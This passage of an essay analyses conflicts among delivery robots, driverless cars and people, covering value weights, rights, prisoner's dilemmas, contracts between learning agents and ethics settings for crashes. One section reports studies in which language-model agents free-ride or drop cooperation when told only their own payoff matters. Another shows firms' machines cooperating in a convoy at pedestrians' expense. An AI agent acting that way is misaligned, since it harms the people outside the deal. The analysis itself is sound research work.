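The maximin rule was supposed to prevent this, but it selects different options for a single encounter and for a whole day. For a single encounter, it selects C, where the longest delay is 20 seconds. Over the day, C delays her by a total of 150 seconds, while B delays each robot by 45 seconds and her not at all, so the rule selects B. To apply the rule over a day, a planner would need to know about her encounters with other companies' robots. Tracking her across the city to find out would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. A standing rule in favor of wheelchair users would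 provide most of the benefit without tracking.

A utilitarian might answer that the mistake is to add seconds instead of utilities. The fifth lost minute of a day probably hurts more than the first, and a sum of utilities would include this. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about consumption, that a utilitarian sum ignores distribution when each person's utility rises linearly with what they consume. When each further loss hurts more than the last, spreading a loss among several people can reduce the total harm.

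Because the SVO formula is linear, it can also rule out a compromise that many people would call obvious. Suppose option C delayed the robot by 22 seconds and the woman by 18, instead of 20 and 15. Its longest delay would still be much shorter than that of A or B, but no angle between 0° and 90° would select it. A scores better than C whenever $w$ is below 1.83, and B scores better than C whenever $w$ is above 1.28, so at least one of them always beats C. Penalizing the *squares* of the delays gives long delays disproportionate weight, and C then has the lowest score, with 808 against 900 for A and 2,025 for B. Schwarting and colleagues mention that prosocial people tend to reduce differences in outcomes as well as raise the total, but a fixed angle accounts only for the total.

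### Claims that are not quantities

Some claims may not belong in a sum. A disabled person's claim to use the sidewalk is arguably a right, and a right is not just a large weight. Suppose the robot gives her seconds double weight and has no wider spot to back into, so its only options are A and B. It will wait for up to 60 seconds, but at 61 it will make her reverse. Any finite weight has such a threshold, and a busy enough operator will eventually reach it. If she has a right of passage, the operator's schedule is the wrong kind of reason to make her reverse.

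Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that common welfare functions depend only on consequences and may leave out duties that society considers important. Designers can add a penalty for violating a duty, but choosing its size is difficult. Korinek and Balwit also see rights as a practical way to express the preferences that society agrees on. A right fixes a few entitlements and leaves everything else open, so people can accept it without first agreeing on a complete welfare function.

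Defenders of weighing reply that rights can conflict. If two wheelchair users arrive at opposite ends of the gap, both have a right to pass and one has to wait. A robot might have to block someone's way for a moment to avoid hitting a child. These cases call for some ranking or weighing of rights against each other, but they don't show that a late meal should be weighed against those rights.

The two approaches can also work in sequence. A rule that forbids robots from making a wheelchair user reverse would eliminate A. The robot would then compare the plain sums of the delays for B and C, and choose C because it totals 35 seconds rather than 45. The wheelchair user would wait 15 seconds for the robot to get out of her way, which is an ordinary part of sharing a sidewalk.

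## When each operator's best choice leaves everyone worse off

Even an operator that gives strangers' time a generous weight cannot set the weights in its rivals' planners. Suppose two firms send delivery robots through the same narrow gap all day, and each can program its robots either to wait their turn or to push through. The invented figures below are the firms' daily profits in hundreds of dollars, with firm A's first.

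| | B waits | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's robots wait, A earns 4 by pushing and 3 by waiting. If B's robots push, A earns 1 by pushing and nothing by waiting. Pushing is better for A whatever B does, so in game theory terms it *dominates* waiting. The same is true for B, so both firms push and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both waited.

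In a *social dilemma* like this one, each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. The version with two players and a dominant choice is the prisoner's dilemma. A firm will push even if it has no malice and understands the table perfectly. Car buyers could face a similar dilemma over how their cars should behave in a crash.

### Conflicts that are not dilemmas

In a pure conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss. If two robots need the last free charging bay, a coin toss can settle who gets it, but no agreement about the bay can make both better off.

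In a coordination problem, the parties want their choices to fit together, and nobody gains by departing from an established arrangement. Robots approaching each other on a wide sidewalk can all keep right or all keep left. Announcing either rule is usually enough, because a robot that breaks it delays itself too. In the two-firm game, announcing that both firms should wait would achieve nothing, because each firm earns more by ignoring the announcement.

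Real encounters often mix the two. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give the example of rival autonomous-car companies that each want to move their own users as fast as possible and together cause congestion that slows everyone. They point out that such problems are especially hard when the parties prefer different ways of cooperating. For instance, both firms at the gap might accept taking turns, while each wants its own robots to go first at lunchtime.

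Whether pushing dominates depends on the payoffs. Suppose two pushing robots jam so badly that each firm loses 2 instead of earning 1. Pushing then no longer dominates, because if A expects B to push, A does better to wait and get 0 than to push and lose 2. In the stable outcomes of this game, known as chicken, one firm pushes and the other gives way, and each would rather be the one that pushes. Worryingly, a firm can win by convincing its rival that its own robots never back up.

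### Making it pay to wait

Suppose the two firms in the original game sign a binding contract under which a firm whose robots push pays the other firm 2. If both push, the payments cancel.

| | B waits | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A pushes** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 3 rather than 2 by waiting if B waits, and 2 rather than 1 if B pushes, so waiting is the better choice whatever B does. Any transfer above 1 would have the same effect, because a firm gains exactly 1 by pushing in either column of the original table. Both firms have reason to sign, since they earn 1 each without the contract and 3 each with it. If both wait, no money changes hands.

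Concern for others could have the same effect. Suppose each firm counted the other's profit at $w$ times its own. If the other firm waits, waiting would be worth $3 + 3w$ and pushing 4. If the other firm pushes, waiting would be worth $4w$ and pushing $1 + w$. Waiting is the better choice in both cases when $w$ is above 1/3, an SVO angle of about 18°, well short of equal concern. But if only one firm adopts this weight, it earns nothing while its rival earns 4.

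It also helps that the robots meet every day. A could wait each day until B first pushes, then push every day after that. B would gain 1 on the day it pushed and lose 2 on every later day, so it should keep waiting unless it values a dollar tomorrow at less than a third of a dollar today. This threat works best between two firms that can see who pushed. On a sidewalk with a dozen operators, a firm may not know whom to retaliate against, and its pushier robots would also hurt the firms that had waited.

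### Cars that cruise to avoid parking

A driverless car between trips can park, go home or drive around. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, compared the costs of these options for 86,453 trips to downtown San Francisco, assuming mostly private ownership. Drivers who paid for parking paid $2.94 an hour on average. An electric car cruising at 2 km/h would cost its owner $0.48 an hour, and cruising was the cheapest option for 40% of the trips. Because driving slowly costs little per hour, owners save money when their waiting cars get stuck in traffic.

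To see whether speeds could fall that low, Millard-Ball added up to 7,500 cruising cars to a simulated street network. At each intersection, a car turned onto the slowest street unless that street was close to gridlock. With 4,000 cruising cars, less than 15% of the number that park downtown at the peak, speeds fell below 2 km/h. The estimated cost of cruising depends heavily on speed. At 14 km/h, the measured afternoon average on the main downtown streets, cruising costs $1.98 an hour and only 6% of trips would use it. At 0.5 km/h, it costs $0.29 an hour.

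The simulation contained only cruising cars, which crawled on a small fraction of the streets. A press release from UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, put the result more dramatically, saying that as few as 2,000 driverless cars would slow downtown traffic to less than 2 miles per hour. Millard-Ball rightly notes that other traffic would slow the cruising cars further, but the simulation doesn't show how much they would delay buses and people driving to a destination.

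Millard-Ball points out that the cruising cars play a coordination game among themselves, because each one's costs fall when the others pick the same streets. Their owners face a dilemma when they travel. If every car uses its cheapest option, the average cost of parking falls from $4.66 to $0.48 per trip, a saving of $4.18. Millard-Ball estimates that the cheaper parking and the extra driving would together more than double vehicle travel to, from and within downtown. An owner who values her time at $20 an hour (an invented figure) loses the whole saving once congestion adds about 12.5 minutes to her trip. Beyond that point, owners like her would all be better off if every car parked, but each would still gain by letting her own car cruise, because it saves her money and barely slows her own trip. Any added congestion hurts bus passengers, who save nothing on parking.

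Millard-Ball expects shared robotaxis to ease the problem without removing it, since a fleet large enough for rush hour has idle cars at midday. Much would depend on the number of companies. Fakhrmoosavi (2023) describes a model of San Francisco in which making ride-hailing cars park between rides raised passenger demand from 115 to 121 a minute and revenue by 22%. Those were conventional cars, but the result suggests that a company with most of the cars on the road could profit from parking them. If five companies share the streets, each bears only part of the delay its own cars cause, so each has less reason to park them. Waymo's empty miles in California don't show whether robotaxis cruise today, because they include trips to pick up passengers.

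A charge for occupying the street would work like the transfer between the two firms, except that the money would go to the public. By Millard-Ball's arithmetic, a charge of $3.52 an hour would remove the advantage of cruising over a $4 parking space.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

A payoff table treats pushing as one decision, whereas a robot pushes through many small movements. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced *sequential social dilemmas*, in which cooperating and defecting are whole patterns of behavior that agents can learn. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, set out the definition using four long-run rewards. $R$ is what each agent gets if both cooperate and $P$ what each gets if both defect. $T$ is what a defector gets from a cooperative partner, who is left with $S$. The conditions are

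$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad T > R, \quad 2R > T + S$$

The two-firm game satisfies all four conditions with $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 4$ and $S = 0$. The last condition means that the firms do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. The chicken version also satisfies all four, so the definition covers games in which defecting isn't always the best reply.

Nishimura and Yonetani applied the idea to a robot in a crowd. Their simulated robot could look for a way around people or beep to make them move, and its reward penalized it both for beeping near people and for getting uncomfortably close. Among 20 pedestrians, it reached its destination in 90.6% of trials, against 70.0% for an existing method, and had about half as many collisions. But among 10 pedestrians, it had nearly twice as many collisions as the existing method (8.6% against 4.6%). The simulated pedestrians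 followed fixed rules and moved away from the beeps, so they never chose whether to cooperate. The main comparison also covers only the robot's success, collisions and travel time, so a robot could score well while delaying everyone else.

Agents that each learn for themselves without communicating usually fail to resolve social dilemmas, according to Vinitsky and colleagues. Researchers often demonstrate this with two simulated apple games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that strips a patch gets more apples now but leaves fewer for the group later.

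### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let selfish learning agents sign contracts like the one between the two firms. One agent proposes a set of payments that depend on what happens in the game, and any other agent can veto it. The payments sum to zero, so they move reward between agents without creating any. After signing, the agents can still act as they like, but their rewards include the payments. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that wants to eat apples can offer another agent a fee for each piece of waste the other removes.

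They proved that, under certain conditions, every stable outcome of the game with contracts gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve together. "Stable" here means that no agent could gain by changing its behavior at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. This is because the proposer has to offer each other agent at least what that agent would get without a contract and can keep the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

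If only firm A may propose a contract, it can keep the whole gain for itself. It can combine the transfer of 2 for pushing with a signing fee of 2 that B pays to A. B then earns 3 − 2 = 1, the same as it would earn without the contract, while A earns 5. (A slightly smaller fee would give B a positive reason to sign.) Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness and suggest limiting the transfers, though this may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose is not a simple fix, because the guarantee can then fail. The theorem also assumes that all the agents can observe the whole game and that nobody can break a contract. Two robot companies would need shared records of who pushed, and a court or arbitrator to collect the money.

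The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, a group of cars approaches a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for every time step before it gets through, and each car loses 1. Cars trained selfishly hurry to the merge and delay the ambulance. With a contract, the ambulance pays each car in proportion to how far behind it the car stays, and a car that gets ahead pays the ambulance. The total reward with contracts was clearly higher than with selfish training, and about the same as with a single controller trained to run all the vehicles.

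That is a success by the measure they chose, but it is an odd model of a road, because the ambulance has to compensate the cars for giving way. Drivers on real roads generally have to give way anyway. A voluntary contract starts from what each party could get without it, so a party that can obstruct others can charge for stopping. On the sidewalk, the woman in the wheelchair would have to pay the delivery robots to let her through.

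### Training agents for the group

Another approach changes how agents learn instead of what they pay each other. An agent that learns by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its settings in whatever direction most reduces its own losses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, replaced this direction with

$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi_c + \lambda\,(\xi + H_c^{T}\xi_c)$$

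Here $\xi_c$ is the gradient of the group's total loss and $\xi$ contains the gradients of the agents' own losses. The term $H_c^{T}\xi_c$ uses the curvature of the group's loss to steer learning toward stable solutions and away from unstable ones. The number $\lambda$ scales the adjustment, and the algorithm sets its sign.

One test was a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that grows and is then split equally. Two players could each contribute up to 1 unit, and the pot grew by half. A player who put in 1 unit got back only 0.75 of it, so selfish players would keep their units and have 2 between them, whereas they would have 3 if both contributed everything. Over 50 runs, the average total was 2.16 for a method based on social value orientation, 2.32 for selfish learners, 2.81 for learners that simply minimized the group's loss, and 2.90 for the new method. In Cleanup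 with five agents, the new method's total was about 56% higher than that of the next best method.

Li and colleagues concede that their test environments are some way from real applications. For separately owned robots there is a more basic obstacle, because the formula needs the losses of every agent in the group. A company can supply these for its own fleet, but rival companies would have to share theirs. Vinitsky and colleagues explain why they might not: a reward function may be a trade secret or contain private data about users, and human road users can't publish a running score of how they are doing. (Their own agents learn from public signs of disapproval, such as honking.)

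### Language models in the same games

Operators might let language models dispatch their robots or bargain with other companies' systems. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined how five commercial models behave when a group has to share a cost. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability $p$ that everyone loses what they have left. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units, while a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of $40(1-p)$ each, so the group gains from reaching the target only if $p$ is above one half.

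In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody. The table gives each player's average contribution at zero risk under the original prompt, one without loaded words such as "disaster", and a neutral prompt with an added statement that only the player's own payoff mattered.

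| Model | Original prompt | Neutral prompt | Own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Much of the cooperation was therefore habitual. At zero risk, one sentence about the goal removed most of it in three of the models, and an operator's instructions to its agent may well include such a sentence.

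Mixed groups failed more often. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. A company that tests an agent only with copies of itself would miss this kind of failure.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents tended to copy whichever earned more. In a population of six, all in one group, copying favored the model that contributed least. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, the fair-sharing Gemini model did best at moderate and high risk. A city with only a few robot companies may be closer to the smaller population, where copying favored low contributions.

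In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve smaller models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, simply reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. In a public-goods game, eight of eleven models started at roughly the human level of contribution, but none ended there. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, whereas people usually contribute less. Allowing players to pay to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible.

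Other models have behaved more like people. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three models rose with the return on contributions and fell over ten rounds, more steeply when the game was in Vietnamese than in English.

More reasoning may make matters worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games, living off other players' contributions. Bin Tareaf found that telling one model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Careful reasoning about its own profit also leads a firm to push at the gap, which makes these results less surprising.

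All of these agents chose actions in text games, so the results are weak evidence of how planners that steer vehicles would behave. They still give some reason to doubt contracts and fines, which work only on agents that respond to payoffs. Most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was 10% or 90%.

### What would I want all of us to do?

Contracts change which action is best for each machine but leave the machine selfish. Loke (2021), in *Designed to Cooperate*, argues instead that designers should make separately owned machines in public spaces try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if there are problems. The argument draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. A Kantian machine chooses the action it would want all the machines to take, whereas a selfish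 machine chooses the action that is best for itself given what the others do.

At the gap, the two methods lead to different choices. Each firm earns 3 if everyone waits and 1 if everyone pushes, so the Kantian machine waits.

Loke illustrates the benefits of cooperation with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a rabbit, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Suppose half a stag is worth 3 and a rabbit 1. Once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by leaving, so this is a coordination problem and not a social dilemma. The only reason to choose the rabbit is doubt that the other hunter will join in. With these numbers, the stag is the better bet if the other hunter is more than one-third likely to do so.

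Loke thinks many encounters between machines resemble the stag hunt, and some surely do. Robots that warn each other about a broken curb all benefit and give up almost nothing. But Loke also wants robots from different companies to go in single file where a walkway narrows, to leave room for pedestrians, and accepts that this may lengthen their journeys. A robot that overtakes the file arrives sooner, so this looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. If a Kantian machine meets a selfish one there, its firm earns nothing and the other firm earns 4. Loke acknowledges that others can exploit a cooperative machine, and suggests that cities could certify robots as cooperative before admitting them, or offer a platform from which robots download common rules. Admission rules would keep out most of the exploiters, though Loke concedes that no test can cover every situation.

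A Kantian machine also needs a definition of "all of us." Two delivery robots that consider only what they would want every delivery robot to do might conclude that pedestrians should step aside. Loke wants robots to cooperate with people too, but admits it is unclear whether the Kantian question works in groups that include humans, because a machine may be unable to answer it adequately.

### People outside the contract

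Contracts have the same difficulty with outsiders. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem concerns the total reward of the agents in the game, and only those agents can propose, veto or receive payments. If the game consists of two robot companies, the total excludes a pedestrian's losses, even if the companies agree to run their robots through the gap in a convoy that does not stop for anyone.

| Plan | Firm A | Firm B | Pedestrians | Firms' total | Everyone's total |
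|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Both wait their turn | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| Convoy | 4 | 4 | −5 | **8** | 3 |

The firms will join the convoy because it solves their dilemma, but it leaves pedestrians worse off than when the firms competed. A cartel works in much the same way, since its members stop undercutting one another and their customers pay higher prices. Cooperation between machines is therefore no evidence of social alignment until someone has checked how it affects everyone else.

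In principle, the pedestrians could pay the firms to wait. The pedestrians lose 5 from the convoy, which earns the firms only 2 more than waiting, so a payment of 3 would leave both sides better off. But thousands of strangers who each lose a few seconds cannot organize a payment, and they would be paying to use a sidewalk that was already open to them.

A city government is the obvious candidate to negotiate on their behalf, because it manages the streets and answers to voters. Its bargaining power depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the firms may keep pushing without a deal, they can refuse any offer that gives them less than 1 each. If their robots need the city's permission to operate, the firms earn nothing without a deal, and the city can insist that the robots wait their turn. Drafting the contract would also help the city, since the proposer collects the whole gain in the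 model of Christoffersen and colleagues. But a city may have its own reasons to please the firms, such as permit fees or jobs, and many people who use its sidewalks live and vote elsewhere.

Disability organizations could represent some of the people with the most to lose. They probably know things that officials overlook, and a veto would protect their members from rules that work well only on average. But no single organization can represent everyone on a sidewalk. For example, blind pedestrians may want robots to make a noise that residents don't want to hear all evening.

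An independent certifier could test whether robots make room for people as well as for each other, although its independence would be doubtful if the operators chose and paid it. Any of these representatives would also need evidence of how the convoy affects people. The firms know how long their robots waited, but nobody will know how long people waited for the robots unless an agreement requires the firms to record it.

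## Who decides how a car treats its passengers and others

In most of the conflicts so far, somebody loses time or money. In a small number of crashes, a car that can no longer stop might have to hit either the people in front of it or a wall, and hitting the wall would kill its passenger. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, but a driverless car follows software that people wrote or trained long before, so somebody decides in advance what the car will do, even if only by ignoring the question. The owner, the manufacturer or the government could make that decision.

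In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) examined what people would want from an autonomous car. They ran six online studies between June and November 2015 and paid a total of 1,928 US participants 25 cents each.

| Study | Participants | What they considered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger or killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
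| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 lives to save | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, while imagining a family member on board | Median likelihood of buying: 50 out of 100 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimizes deaths |
| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among ways to program a car | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
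| 5 | 376 | A law that enforces the sacrifice | Average support below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of buying: 21 with the law, 59 without it |

People approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and were happy for others to own them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to leave the cars that would save more lives to other people.

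The purchase figures deserve some caution. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and giving a low number on a slider had no consequences for participants. In Study 3, participants also pictured a relative's death just before answering the purchase question, which car buyers are not usually asked to do. And 33 points out of 100 is far from a refusal. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the large gap in Study 6 reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public issue and may not last.

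### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Later studies have also found a preference for self-protection, but more willingness to act against it. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, cite work by Liu and Liu in which people were more inclined to use cars that protect their passengers and to pay extra for them. Mayer and colleagues' five experiments, with 2,770 participants recruited in Germany, added the pedestrian's point of view, which most earlier research had left out.

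In four of the experiments, the researchers told each participant to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The participants saw sketches of a car that would either hit an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or hit whoever was on the road, and they had 15 seconds to choose. Two experiments varied the number of pedestrians from one to ten, and two varied the number of passengers. Participants in the pedestrian's role were always the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those in the passenger's role were the least willing. The two groups still differed when the choice was between ten lives and one. But most people in the passenger's role would have given up their own life to save two or more pedestrians.

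To test whether people answer such questions to look good, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0% wanted the car to sacrifice the passengers. Other participants read two statements, one saying the car should do this and one about their month of birth, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of them. This hid each person's view, but the researchers knew from birth statistics how often the second statement would be true, so they could calculate what share of the group wanted the passengers sacrificed. The result was 40.1%, which suggests that wanting to look good had little effect on the direct answers.

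This is consistent with the 2015 surveys. Mayer and colleagues asked what the car should do, and when Bonnefon and colleagues asked the same question, they also found wide approval of self-sacrifice. The gap appeared when Bonnefon and colleagues asked what people would buy.

Moral judgments also shift with circumstances. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. People in a hurry were more likely to sacrifice the passenger and spare the pedestrian, while people with time to think leaned towards saving the larger number. Krügel reports a representative German survey about maneuvers that divide risk among road users, and people accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of others. The dilemma may therefore be milder when a car shifts small risks than when it must choose a victim.

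### When people can choose equal treatment

The best-known research on these crashes is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose between pairs of unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that participants preferred to save the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status. But participants had to pick a victim each time and could not ask the car to ignore such traits.

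In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) divided 2,352 American and British participants into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7% chose to save the women. The other group could also choose to have cars treat both equally, and 97.9% did. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

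Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favored equality, because the first two options used the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, did not. The third option could just as accurately have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording on another 843 people. With that wording, support for equal treatment dropped by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

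Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who adjusted sliders to state their preferences, with the midpoint representing equal treatment. The most common position on gender, fitness and status was equal treatment. On age, users still favored the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have biased some users' answers toward those positions, so the disagreement about age remains unresolved.

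Both methods gave the same result for passengers against pedestrians, and the most common answer was to treat them equally. Many people apparently think that being inside the car should not count for or against anyone.

Surveys like these can show which rules people would find outrageous, which matters to anyone who wants a rule to last, but they can't show that a rule is right. Bigman and Gray ask what would follow if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The results might well have revealed a racial bias, and nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. The answers are also of limited use to engineers, because participants usually knew for certain who would die, while a real car has only rough estimates. An engineer can't work out from 76% approval of a sacrifice at what probability the car should swerve.

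### The argument for one setting for everyone

If people approve of one kind of car and buy another, their free choices may work against their own interests. Gogoll and Müller argued this in 2016. They contrasted a *personal ethics setting*, which each owner chooses, with a *mandatory ethics setting*, which is the same in every car, and defended the mandatory one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Owners who are free to choose will have their cars protect them.
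2. If all owners do so, everyone runs a higher risk of dying than if all cars minimized deaths.
3. No owner can remove that risk by changing her own car.
4. A common setting that minimizes deaths is therefore in everyone's interest.

Suppose everyone in a town rides and walks equally often. Each year, every resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being alone in a car that must kill either her or three people on the road. Because each such crash threatens three others, she also has a three-in-a-million chance of being one of those three. The table gives each resident's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

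| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Her car minimizes deaths** | 1 | 4 |
| **Her car protects her** | 0 | 3 |

Like the two robot firms, the residents are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each resident lowers her own risk by 1 in a million if her car protects her, but when everyone makes that choice, each faces a risk of 3 in a million instead of 1. A mandatory setting keeps the risk at 1 in a million.

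The surveys only partly support the idea that owners will choose self-protection. People say they would buy cars that protect their passengers first, but many of them also think cars should not do this. The manufacturer's incentives may matter more than the owner's conscience. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect manufacturers to favor passengers, since passengers choose which car to buy or rent. In a robotaxi, the operator chooses one setting for the whole fleet, and few riders are likely to ask about it.

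A more serious difficulty is that real people don't all ride and walk equally often. Someone who only walks has a risk of 3 in a million if all cars protect their passengers and none if all cars minimize deaths, so she only gains from the common setting. Someone who rides everywhere, and whose chance of being one of the three people on the road is only 0.5 in a million, has a total risk of 0.5 if all cars protect their passengers and 1 if they minimize deaths. The common setting makes her less safe, so it isn't in everyone's interest. One can still defend it as fair because her car creates the danger and the walker doesn't, but that is a different argument, and it won't persuade a frequent rider who was promised a personal benefit. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "everyone" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. If it excludes pedestrians, the setting could resemble the robot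 firms' convoy, a bargain at the expense of people outside it.

Bonnefon and colleagues object that if a mandate puts buyers off, people will keep driving themselves, and the extra crashes may kill more people than the setting saves. Suppose, hypothetically, that driverless cars would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 200, and that a common setting would save another 2 people a year. A mandate that delayed the change by one year would lead to 800 more deaths, and the setting would take 400 years to save that many people. The setting matters only in rare crashes, while adoption affects every trip. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that even if every driverless car protected its passengers, accidents would still decline, because the cars would not speed, text or drive drunk.

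But the rarity of these crashes also weakens the objection. A buyer who understood that the mandate added one chance in a million to her yearly risk, and that the car removed a far larger risk, would have little reason to refuse the car. Bonnefon and colleagues expect people to be swayed more by how vivid such crashes are than by how rare they are. They may be right, but the evidence is a survey that asked people to imagine the crash before answering.

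### A knob for the owner

Contissa and colleagues consider the opposite arrangement, an "Ethical Knob" that lets the passenger set the car to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, an egoistic car always sacrifices others to save its passengers, and an impartial car saves the larger number of people.

Since real crashes involve probabilities, they also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets $1 - x$. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p$ and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability $q$, the car swerves when

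$$x\,p < (1 - x)\,q$$

| Passenger's weight | Risk to passenger if it swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it goes straight | The two scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Go straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 and 0.01 | Go straight |

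The knob's setting $x$ is another way to express the weight $w$ from the sidewalk example, since $w = (1 - x)/x$. A setting of 0.6 gives a stranger's life two-thirds of the weight of the passenger's, which corresponds to an SVO angle of about 34°. In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this and want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be.

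Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others when that is the only way to save their own lives. This defense of *necessity* could cover a driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians because swerving would kill her. It may not cover a programmer who makes the same choice for her, because the programmer is not in danger. If the passenger sets the knob, the person who chooses is again the person whose life is at stake. She might still have to pay damages, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings.

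Such a surcharge could achieve some of what a mandate would. In the imaginary town, a protective setting lowers the owner's risk by one in a million and raises the risk to others by three in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the setting is worth $10 a year to her and costs the others $30. If her insurer charged her the full $30, the impartial setting would be the better deal. However, insurers will charge that much only if victims' families can win full damages. A rich owner might also pay the $30 without noticing, which would let people buy priority in a crash.

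Even the impartial position on the knob needs a definition. Contissa and colleagues describe a case where going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three bystanders. Going straight causes fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. A maximin rule would swerve, because the person at greatest risk then faces a 60% chance of death instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, and it does look odd from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows which of the four people they will be. Each would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it went straight.

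*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both, arguing that programming a car to choose one human life over another does serious moral damage. But if a car without such a setting always brakes in its lane, its designers can foresee that it will hit whoever is in the lane when it can't stop in time. Krügel makes a similar point about ordinary traffic, where "hitting the brakes" does not remove the question of who bears the risk.

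### What Germany decided

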